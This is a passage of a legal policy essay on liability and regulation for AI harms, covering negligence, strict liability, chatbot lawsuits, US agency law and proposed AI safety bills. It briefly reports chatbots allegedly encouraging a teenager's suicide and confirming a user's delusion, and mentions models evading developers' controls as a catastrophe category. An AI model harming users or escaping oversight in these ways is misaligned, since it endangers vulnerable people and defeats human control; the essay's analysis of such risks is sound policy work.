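A statute that merely repeated the words "reasonable care" would change less than its supporters or opponents might expect. It would mainly change who can enforce the duty and when. A negligence claim needs an injured person, whereas the commerce secretary could ask for proof of care before anybody was hurt. This would be a large improvement for a risk that might kill thousands of people. But officials would have to decide from forecasts what care requires, whereas courts worked it out by examining past accidents, such as burnt cottages and sunken barges.

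The existing duty also covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Hugging Face might have faced the same obstacle if it had sued over lost staff time rather than broken machines. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where an AI agent does something that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it. Legislatures could also fill this gap. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two pending bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

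### Six things that helped the courts

Courts were able to work out what "reasonable care" requires because ordinary negligence cases had several features that helped them. Some of these features are missing for AI harms of any size, and others are missing only when the harm is catastrophic.

| What helped | Everyday AI harms, such as a chatbot injuring a user | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases came up often | Present | Missing |
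| Money could make up for the harm | Partly present | Mostly missing |
| Defendants could pay | Present for large developers | Missing for the worst losses |
| Outsiders could see what the defendant did | Partly present | Partly present |
| Practice changed slowly | Missing | Missing |
| People roughly agreed on what was reasonable | Often present | Mostly missing |

Courts make a standard like reasonable care more precise by deciding cases about accidents, so they can do little to refine it for AI catastrophes if these are rare or, as everyone hopes, never happen. If a catastrophe happened every twenty years and one in ten led to a judgment, courts would issue one ruling every two hundred years on average. Near misses are more common, but they rarely cause losses large enough to justify a lawsuit.

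Courts can order a company to pay a bereaved family, though money is a poor substitute for the person. They have more trouble with harms that have no particular victim, such as damage to an election. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate", so liability may be weakest for the largest harms.

People harmed by AI often can't see what went wrong. If a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside the system. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer that somebody was at fault.

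Ramakrishnan would build on this by letting a jury find a developer careless whenever its model has clearly malfunctioned, without other evidence of carelessness. He argues that having to gather such evidence makes suing more expensive and lowers victims' settlements. His proposal would work well for a chatbot that urges a child to kill himself. It would help less if a terrorist built a weapon by asking a model a series of questions that each looked innocent, because the model would not have clearly malfunctioned.

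Courts may also refuse to hold a company responsible for what someone else, such as that terrorist, did with its product. The modern trend is to hold the company responsible only if it could have foreseen the misuse. AI companies have warned about misuse so often that they could hardly call it unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. States have disagreed about whether gun manufacturers should be liable, and they may disagree about AI companies too.

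The pace of change in AI makes a duty of reasonable care harder to apply to small and large harms alike. By the time a court rules in 2030 on a precaution from 2026, developers may have stopped using it. Broad rulings, such as one that developers must monitor their agents, would last longer but give engineers less guidance.

Jurors can judge many everyday cases. They know, for example, that a decent person wouldn't help a boy write a suicide note. But they have no comparable experience of testing whether a model could help someone make a virus, so they would have to rely on expert witnesses. Many of the leading experts have close professional and social ties to AI companies.

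### When the damages exceed what the company has

A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer has $50 billion, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Society's expected loss is $100 million, but the developer's is only $5 million. A $3 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $50 million, but it would reduce the developer's by only $2.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

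Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. In this case, it would give the developer a weaker reason to take the precaution than a duty of reasonable care would, although many people assume the opposite.

| | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving for the developer | Does it spend the $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | No |
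| Negligence, if the law clearly requires the precaution | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | Yes |

Under strict liability, the precaution only reduces the chance that the developer will go bankrupt paying damages, whereas under negligence it frees the developer from liability altogether. The economist Steven Shavell set out the general version of this result in 1986. But if the precaution cost $6 million, neither rule would give the developer enough reason to take it, even though society would gain far more than that.

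Compulsory insurance might help by making developers pay for more of the risk in advance. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers usually insist on a cap and may find it impossible to price unprecedented disasters.

The result also depends on the developer knowing that the law requires the precaution. For catastrophic risks, this is the hardest part.

### Pricing a $10 billion risk

Suppose a model could cause a $10 billion loss, and a precaution would remove the risk completely. Under Hand's formula, a reasonable developer should take the precaution if it costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by $10 billion.

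| Probability of the loss | Most that a reasonable developer should spend |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |

If honest experts put the probability of a catastrophe anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand, the care the law requires varies by a factor of a thousand. The café owner's duty to salt her steps also depended on an uncertain probability, but customers slip on ice often enough that people can roughly estimate it.

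A court could try averaging the experts' estimates. Suppose a thorough outside test costs $1 million and would remove the risk. If the judge thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the optimists are right (one in a million) and a 10 per cent chance that the pessimists are (one in a thousand), the expected loss is

0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $10,000,000 = $1,009,000

and the developer should have paid for the test. If she gives the pessimists only a 5 per cent chance, the expected loss falls to $509,500 and skipping the test was reasonable. The calculation does show that a developer can't ignore the pessimists just because they are probably wrong. But it would be strange for a verdict worth billions to depend on whether they have a 5 or a 10 per cent chance of being right, which nobody knows how to measure.

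Experience will not settle the matter soon either. People would need to see about 3,000 model releases pass without catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the risk per release was below 1 in 1,000. No developer will release that many frontier models, and the later ones would differ so much from the earlier ones that a safe record would be weak evidence about new models.

In the meantime, each developer has to use its own estimate of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about something like the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be whoever has most overestimated the value of the prize. If five companies judge the same danger and one badly underestimates it, that company will probably release its model first. After a catastrophe, hindsight is likely to make jurors overestimate how great the danger was beforehand.

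The formula is still useful for precautions that cost so little that a developer should take them at any probability in the table. A court can also find that a company was careless to ignore warnings, as Menlove did, without putting a number on the risk. For example, a jury might well decide that a careful company would have noticed the Hugging Face break-in before its victim did. Courts can therefore probably use negligence law to set a minimum for frontier developers, but they are much less able to use it to decide whether a developer should spend $1 million or $10 million beyond that minimum.

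The California legislature came close to stating Hand's idea in SB 53. As Ramakrishnan notes, it recognised in the statute's findings that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. But the statute does not make this a duty, and it gives no guidance on how to work out the proportion.

### Comparing developers with one another

Courts rarely do such calculations anyway. They often compare a defendant with others in the same business, and voluntary safety standards make this possible for AI. If most frontier developers test their models for a dangerous ability before release, a developer that skipped the test would struggle to persuade a jury that it had been careful. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law has already pushed companies towards better testing and controls in computer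 security.

Some promises that companies call voluntary may therefore acquire legal force. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that included internal and external safety audits. The accord is not binding, according to AP. But if a signatory skipped an audit and its model then injured someone, the victim's lawyer would certainly cite the broken promise in a negligence suit.

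If a handful of AI companies all do very little, the standard of care could stay low. Courts may demand more than an industry's usual practice, as Hand wrote in *The T.J. Hooper*, but he could point to a tug company that already supplied radios. A judge who wanted AI developers to do more than any of them already does would have to work out what to require, and Calo says norms about reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging.

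Complaints about vagueness also have some force because there is little settled practice. Roll Call (2026) describes a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would make chatbot developers "exercise reasonable care" to prevent "reasonably foreseeable" harms to users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this duty vague and onerous and thinks it could slow development. A small company building its first chatbot might reasonably agree. The objection is weaker for frontier developers, who help create the practice that courts will look at and have the resources to do more than the minimum.

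### What the chatbot lawsuits have settled

Courts have begun to hear cases about the kinds of AI injury that are frequent. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal trial judge refused to dismiss most of her case, so her negligence and product-liability claims could go ahead. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

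Ramakrishnan cites the ruling as early evidence that victims of very bad chatbot behaviour will be able to find enough proof of carelessness to reach a jury. The ruling is quite weak evidence of this, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. Garcia's case had reached the same stage as May Donoghue's, and both ended in settlements. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, so no jury decided what a careful chatbot company would have done.

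Other plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in California's courts on a single day in November 2025, and by August 2026 Axios had counted a dozen suits that blamed ChatGPT for deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. One complaint concerns a man who killed his mother after the chatbot allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring to kill him.

Even many lawsuits may produce little law about reasonable care. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* describes a case over a teenager's suicide in which the parents sued OpenAI for both strict liability and negligence, over the chatbot's design and its lack of warnings. Claiming both was sensible because the parents need to win on only one. But if they win on strict liability, the court may never have to decide how careful OpenAI should have been.

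Legislatures have also moved faster than the courts. In 2025, before Garcia's case settled, California passed a statute that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

Some rulings in these cases will matter for larger disasters. If courts decide that a model is a product, or that a developer owes a duty to people who never used it, later judges can apply those decisions to a cyberattack or an epidemic. Rulings on breach will carry over much less well. A jury's finding that a chatbot should have directed a suicidal boy to a helpline does not help a later court decide how a developer should have tested for biological weapons risks.

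### Could a judge decide beforehand?

Some proposals for catastrophic risk would have judges decide before any injury has occurred, unlike in the chatbot cases. In October 2026 Anthropic was pitching its own draft bill to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

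Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to say whether a developer took reasonable care. The usual reply is that courts already decide hard cases about surgery and bridges with the help of expert witnesses. This works when the experts share a body of knowledge and disagree about how it applies to one patient or bridge, but it is less convincing when their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a thousand. Still, a judge can recognise when a developer has no evidence for its safety claims, and under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would examine the models first.

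### Making developers pay even if they were careful

Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what reasonable care is. Judges already impose it on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a city. They are reluctant to add to the list, and Calo thinks they are unlikely to add AI if they consider it socially useful. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, therefore wants state legislatures to add AI to the list instead.

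The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that would declare the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would have to pay for any catastrophic harm their models caused, whether or not they had been careless. Catastrophic harm includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injuries to at least 500 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A victim could recover the full damages from any developer that contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Businesses that only used the model would not be liable.

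The deaths can come from separate events. If a single developer's models caused a hundred separate suicides within twelve months, these would count as a catastrophe, and the families would not have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. With ninety-nine suicides, they would have to prove it, because the bill keeps the reasonable care standard for smaller harms.

The bill's central premise is that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. This may well be true, but that doesn't mean developers should pay for all the remaining harm, because they don't receive all the benefits. Suppose a careful developer expects to earn $15 million from releasing a model, the public would gain a further $100 million, and the expected harm that care can't prevent is $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $5 million, so it wouldn't release the model, and society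 would miss a net gain of $95 million. Under negligence, it would release the model. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main reasons to prefer negligence.

However, a negligence rule can err in the other direction. If the public's extra gain were only $1 million, releasing the model would leave society $4 million worse off, but the developer would still release it because careful companies don't pay damages. Which error is more common depends on how much of a model's value its developer captures, which probably differs a great deal between a new vaccine and a slightly better chatbot.

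Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because it covers many situations. Product liability usually applies to things companies sell, so it may not reach a model that thieves steal or one that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI had not sold anything to Hugging Face, and it never intended to release one of the two models involved. A duty of reasonable care can apply in all of these situations.

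Congress could also combine the two approaches. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would let people sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care in designing its system. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would also make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they had taken "all possible care". That would help someone injured by a chatbot, but it would not solve the problem of a developer that can't afford to pay for a catastrophe. Neither would the Future of Life Institute's bill, which has no insurance requirement.

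### The danger of knowing too much

Under negligence law, a developer that looks for dangers and records what it finds creates evidence that someone could use against it, and better court decisions might not fix this problem. Suppose its engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid. If the attack happens, the victims' lawyers will show the jury that estimate and ask why the company did so little. A company that never looked for the danger has no such document, though the lawyers could argue that it should have looked.

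A negligence standard can discourage developers from investigating risks, because their findings can be used against them in court. This problem is more serious for AI than for familiar hazards, because nobody outside the companies knows enough to discover most of the dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, or treat such work as evidence of care. SB 53 partly does this by making large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Strict liability would also reduce the problem, since a company that has to pay whether or not it was careful gains less by staying ignorant. But the Future of Life Institute's bill would preserve negligence claims, so a developer's risk documents could still be used against it when the harm fell short of a catastrophe.

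Ramakrishnan defends negligence at length but concludes that liability after the event is inadequate for frontier AI and in some ways perverse. He wants government institutions or neutral experts to check, before anyone gets hurt, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

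## Agencies, standards bodies and auditors as alternatives to courts

A judge who reads about a dangerous AI experiment in the newspaper can't open an investigation. Courts wait for someone to bring a case, partly because they would look biased if they started cases themselves, and by then the harm has usually happened. Residual lawmaking power is the power to decide what a law means in cases its text did not settle. A legislature can leave all of this power to courts, keep some by amending its statutes, or give some to an agency that can act before harm occurs.

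### When a regulator does better than a court

Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete Law*, offer a theory of who should hold this power. Like Hart, they think no general law can settle every case in advance, so legislators can only choose what kind of gap to leave. Negligence law describes a bad outcome without listing the acts that cause it, which leaves its boundaries unclear. Criminal codes usually list acts precisely and therefore miss some. In late nineteenth-century Germany, for example, some people connected their homes to power lines without paying. The highest court acquitted them of theft because it did not consider electricity an asset that could be stolen, and the legislature had to add a new offence in 1900. English and American courts were more willing to stretch the old law, but they too could act only after somebody had taken the electricity.

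Pistor and Xu use "regulator" to mean a body that can keep changing its rules and enforce them without waiting for a complaint. They compare it to a police officer who stops a driver because of how they are driving, before anybody gets hurt.

Regulators are expensive, so Pistor and Xu recommend them only if the harm would spread too widely for courts to remedy afterwards and officials can identify in advance the kinds of conduct likely to cause it. Company directors can betray their shareholders in too many ways to list, but the losses mostly stay inside one company, so courts can handle these cases. Widespread stock fraud is better suited to a regulator because it can damage a whole economy, and officials can at least require every company to disclose the same basic facts.

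Pistor and Xu's main evidence is the history of financial markets. English judges hesitated to make directors pay for careless false statements because they thought words were different from deeds. Parliament overruled them in 1890, but swindlers invented new methods faster than either courts or Parliament could respond. Stock exchanges began to police disclosure, and state regulators followed. Pistor and Xu find that regulators emerged in the United States and Germany for similar reasons. This shows that people lost patience with courts, but not that regulators did much better, and Enron collapsed 67 years after Congress created the SEC.

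Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, because the harm could be enormous. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because nobody could have listed beforehand everything that went wrong in the Hugging Face break-in. Pistor and Xu think courts and legislatures fail most badly when the potential harm is large and the harmful conduct is hard to specify in advance. They suggest letting a regulator extend its rules to new conduct as evidence arrives, as American securities law lets the SEC do.

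Pistor and Xu also think medicines, nuclear plants and aviation need regulators, though they admit that the mistakes behind disasters in these fields are hard to specify in advance. That admission is in tension with their second condition. But the examples suggest a way to meet the condition, because a regulator can require the same trials of every drug without knowing which mistake a trial will uncover. A regulator could likewise require standard tests of AI models. Pistor and Xu worried about the cost of watching every company continuously, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers.

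The main objection is that regulators make mistakes and can be captured, meaning that they serve the companies they regulate instead of the public. Pistor and Xu rule out capture by assuming that legislatures, courts and regulators all want what is best for society. They do accept, in the abstract of a companion paper (Pistor and Xu 2004), that regulators may wrongly stop useful activities.

A regulator can also fail by treating compliance as a formality. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures let people overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". They present aviation as a better model. But American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the aircraft crashed.

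AI experts' close ties to the companies are as much a problem for regulators as for courts. The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, by Ziosi and others, discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives incident reports. A regulator would often depend on people who used to work for the companies or might like to, though this doesn't mean that anyone's judgment is corrupt.

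### A century of "unfair"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has spent more than a hundred years working out what "unfair" means. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it banned "unfair methods of competition" without listing them, because legislators expected businesses to quickly invent new methods that a list wouldn't cover. In 1931 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from acting against the seller of Marmola, a dubious obesity cure, because the agency hadn't shown harm to competitors. Congress responded in 1938 by also banning "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

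The FTC mostly works case by case. Its staff investigate a company and draft a complaint, and the company usually settles. The FTC then publishes the complaint and the agreed order, which often lasts 20 years. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog pointed out in 2014 that privacy lawyers study these orders much as they would precedents. Other companies can therefore learn more from the FTC's published complaints than they could from a private settlement.

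A company may settle with an agency because fighting would cost too much, so settlements, unlike precedents, can rest on a legal theory that no judge has tested.

Congress has sometimes pushed back. In 1978 the FTC's staff proposed banning television advertising to young children, partly on the ground that it was unfair. The *Washington Post* accused the agency of trying to become a "national nanny", and Congress briefly let the agency's funding run out. In 1980 the FTC issued a policy statement explaining what it meant by "unfair", and in 1994 Congress wrote a version of that test into the statute. A practice is now unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This process worked about as well as the division of work over false promises in mail fraud, except that an agency wrote the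 first version instead of a court.

Courts still review how agencies enforce vague standards, and can require an agency's orders to be more specific than the standard itself. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole card details from hundreds of thousands of guests. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it what security was required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected this defence, partly because a company that has already been hacked twice should suspect that its security is inadequate. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to make its data security reasonable, because the order didn't explain how.

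An agency can also reverse a decision more easily than a court. In December 2024 the FTC finalised an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A year later, under a new president, the agency cancelled the order, although the statute's ban on "unfair" practices had not changed. This flexibility will appeal to people who want AI law to keep up with the technology, but it may worry a developer planning a two-year project.

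### What *Loper Bright* changed

For about forty years, federal agencies also had the advantage of the *Chevron* doctrine. As the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains, the doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. This gave agencies much of the residual lawmaking power over the statutes they administered.

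In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing businesses objected to a federal agency making them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The Supreme Court held that judges must use their independent judgment about what a statute means, and may no longer defer to an agency just because the text is ambiguous.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still let an agency define a particular term, fill in the details of a scheme, or regulate within a loose limit such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge decides where the agency's authority ends. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) notes that, within that boundary, courts still defer to the agency's policy choices and findings of fact if they are reasonable and the evidence supports them.

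Suppose Congress is choosing between two clauses:

- **Clause A.** "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm."
- **Clause B.** "A developer shall take the precautions against catastrophic harm that the Secretary determines, by regulation, to be appropriate."

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce decides that two outside laboratories must test every model before release, and a developer sues. Under Clause A, the judge decides whether reasonable care includes a second laboratory. She may find the Secretary's opinion persuasive, but she can reject it. Under Clause B, she asks whether outside testing is a precaution against catastrophic harm, which it plainly is, and whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. If so, she must uphold the rule, even if she thinks one laboratory would have been enough. But Clause B wouldn't let the Secretary regulate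 the political views in a chatbot's answers, because they have nothing to do with catastrophic harm.

Both clauses are about equally vague, but Clause A addresses its vague word to developers, while Clause B addresses it to an official. A drafter who wants an agency to decide therefore has to name it, because "reasonable" alone will probably leave the decision with a court.

Lawyers still disagree about how much discretion agencies have under older statutes whose drafters weren't thinking about the question. The fisheries statute behind *Loper Bright* calls for measures that are "necessary and appropriate" to conserve fish. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, uses those words as an example of how agencies could once treat ambiguity as implied authority. But when a federal judge in Rhode Island reconsidered the companion case in July 2025 without *Chevron*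 deference, he ruled for the agency again. Mulvey and Pepson (2026) write in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* that the Supreme Court left questions unresolved, including how courts should police such grants of discretion.

### How much Congress can hand over

The Constitution lets Congress delegate power to an agency only if it gives the agency what courts call an "intelligible principle" to follow, as *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) notes. This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court struck down two delegations in 1935 and had not struck down another on this ground by the time it returned to the subject in 2025.

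Some proposals for AI closely resemble the scheme the Court rejected in one of the 1935 cases. Congress had let trade associations write "codes of fair competition" for their own industries, which became law once the president approved them. The Schechter brothers, Brooklyn poultry sellers, were prosecuted under the poultry code for offences that included selling an unfit chicken. The Court held that Congress had given the president far too little guidance about what a fair code was. It contrasted his power to approve codes with the procedure at the FTC, which had to hold hearings and base its decisions on evidence.

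The modern case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies must pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much. Congress had set no maximum but had required the funding to be "sufficient" for purposes described in the statute. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this gave the FCC enough guidance, because a sum well beyond what is needed is more than sufficient.

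The challengers also objected that a private company calculated how much money the fund would need. The Court rejected this objection because the company worked under the FCC's supervision and the FCC made the final decision. A federal AI law can therefore probably let private experts propose tests and measurements if an official approves them. A law that made a private auditor's opinion binding without that approval would be riskier.

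These limits apply to Congress, and state courts apply their own versions to state legislatures. The Supreme Court also expects Congress to clearly authorize a federal agency before the agency claims power over a question of vast economic importance. An agency that tried to license frontier models under an old, general statute would probably lose in court.

### Who fills the gaps in AI law

Legislators writing AI laws have relied on several kinds of outsider to supply the details.

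| Arrangement | Who writes the content | Who reviews it | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | The European Commission and member states | Interpret the AI Act for itself, and cancel or change fines |
| EU technical standards | European standards bodies | The Commission, before they gain legal effect | Interpret both the standards and the Act |
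| Illinois audits | The developer, in its own framework | An outside auditor, then state officials | Decide whether the developer broke the law, if the attorney general sues |
| California's voluntary verifiers | The verifiers, who propose their own methods | A state agency | Treat an audit as relevant evidence and still rule either way |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Congress, a Commerce Department official and licensed verifiers | The Commerce Department | Interpret the statute, and overturn rules or final orders that are unlawful or arbitrary |

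The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts finished in July 2025, replaces this phrase with specific deadlines that an engineer can follow without calling a lawyer. A developer that signs the code promises an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

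The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign has to persuade the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The EU's courts have the final word on what the Act means, so the Commission can't use the code or its own guidelines to extend it. The guidelines explain, among other things, when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for it.

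The code is much less definite about how safe a model has to be. Each developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk and justifies them to the Commission. Outside experts could agree on deadlines for filing reports, but apparently not on how much risk the public should accept. Those experts were also unelected, so it would have been strange to let them decide that for the public.

### Standards that engineers write

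The code is supposed to fill the gap until Europe has formal technical standards. Under EU law, the Commission can ask private standards bodies to turn a statute's general requirements into detailed specifications. Once the Commission accepts a specification and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the specification is presumed to have obeyed the law. The EU already regulates toys, lifts and medical devices this way.

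These standards bodies know much more about engineering than judges do, but many of their committee members work for the companies that will have to comply. They are also slow, and missed their original 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act. They used to charge people to read their standards. In 2024 the EU's highest court ordered the Commission to give two non-profit groups access to standards on toy safety, because the standards formed part of EU law and people should be able to find out what the law is. The same court had held in 2016 that it could interpret such standards, so judges can still decide what the details written by engineers mean.

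The best-known AI standard in the United States is a voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kierans and colleagues argue that negligence law already gives this framework some legal force, as it may do for companies' voluntary promises. SB 53 also gives standards a legal role by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate them into their own frameworks. Kierans and colleagues want the NIST framework to require written records of how a company weighed its risks, which an auditor or judge could later check.

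### Auditors who need a licence

Illinois's yearly outside audits of AI developers begin in 2028. According to the National Law Review, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a redacted summary. The auditor should catch a developer that breaks its commitments, but will have little to check if the framework contains almost none.

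California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors themselves. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organisations propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they have the necessary expertise. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive.

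The companion law, AB 1405, covers any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who worked for the client in the past 12 months and was responsible there for the subject of the audit.

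These rules are sensible, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did with Andersen. Although SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to please the developer.

In an order of 18 September, Newsom asked experts whether California should go further and require frontier developers to host verifiers permanently in their laboratories. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the experts would also consider whether developers' frameworks should be checked against standards that a verifier deems adequate. Such checks would fix the weakness in the Illinois law, but they would also give a private organisation a great deal of power over what counts as safe.

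The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would do much of this. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate and whether it was keeping its promises. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the verifiers, but the verifiers would propose the tests. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, favors this arrangement because Congress wouldn't fix one testing method in law and competing verifiers could improve theirs.

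This arrangement would probably survive *Consumers' Research*, since the Under Secretary would have to approve each verifier's methods and could revoke its licence. It has more practical problems:

- **A developer could ignore the advice.** It would have to answer each of the verifier's recommendations in writing, but the bill sets no penalty for one that honestly answers that it will do nothing. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation. Otherwise the verifier could only publicise the problem or, if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
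- **Victims could almost never sue the verifier.** After a catastrophe, they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A small verifier could never pay for a catastrophe anyway, so the threat of a lawsuit would add less than one might think. But without it, the verifier's main reason to be careful would be the fear of losing its licence.
- **The regulator might be weak.** The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. It provides fees to pay for a register of developers but no other money, and a critic on the forum LessWrong made the same complaint in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

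Courts would have more say over what the bill means than over how the Secretary applies it. The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" and doesn't let the Secretary redefine it, so after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide what the phrase means. She would defer much more to the Secretary on whether a particular model posed such a risk, because she could overturn the Secretary's final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The Secretary could also suspend a model provisionally for up to 45 days, and unless a final order followed, no court could review that suspension except on constitutional grounds. This would let the Secretary act quickly in an emergency, but 45 days is a long time to close part of a company's business without having to convince a judge.

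An earlier draft seems to have given officials even more power. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a government AI centre would have decided how much risk was "acceptable", with advice from security agencies and outside experts. The July bill replaced this with a definition in the statute, so courts have the final say over what it means and the verifiers apply it.

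The bill may change again before a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan was rewriting it, perhaps without her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so Illinois and California might be able to keep stricter audit rules.

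## Ways to draft an AI safety law that courts can develop

Badly chosen words in a law limit what judges, agencies and auditors can do with it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use "loss of control" without defining it. Legislatures have several options between leaving such a term undefined and trying to define it completely, and most of them are much older than AI.

### What makes a legal definition good

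In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2021) draws on EU law, US law and good legislative practice to derive six tests for a legal definition. He applies them to existing definitions of "artificial intelligence".

| A good definition is | It fails if | How definitions of "AI" do |
|---|---|---|
| Not too wide | It covers things that need no regulation | Badly, because they include programs that play games |
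| Not too narrow | It leaves out things that need regulation | Badly, because some cover only systems that achieve their goals, which leaves out a driverless car that can't recognise pedestrians |
| Precise | People can't tell clearly whether a case falls inside it | Badly, because experts dispute what intelligence is |
| Understandable | People without expert knowledge couldn't apply it, even in principle | Debatable, because films have given people misleading ideas of AI |
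| Practicable | Applying it takes a lot of effort or unusual information | Debatable, because some would need tests that no court could run |
| Durable | Technical progress soon makes it obsolete | Well, because some have lasted for decades |

These tests conflict. The term "AI" has lasted partly because it is so vague, while a threshold of 10^26 operations is precise but will go out of date.

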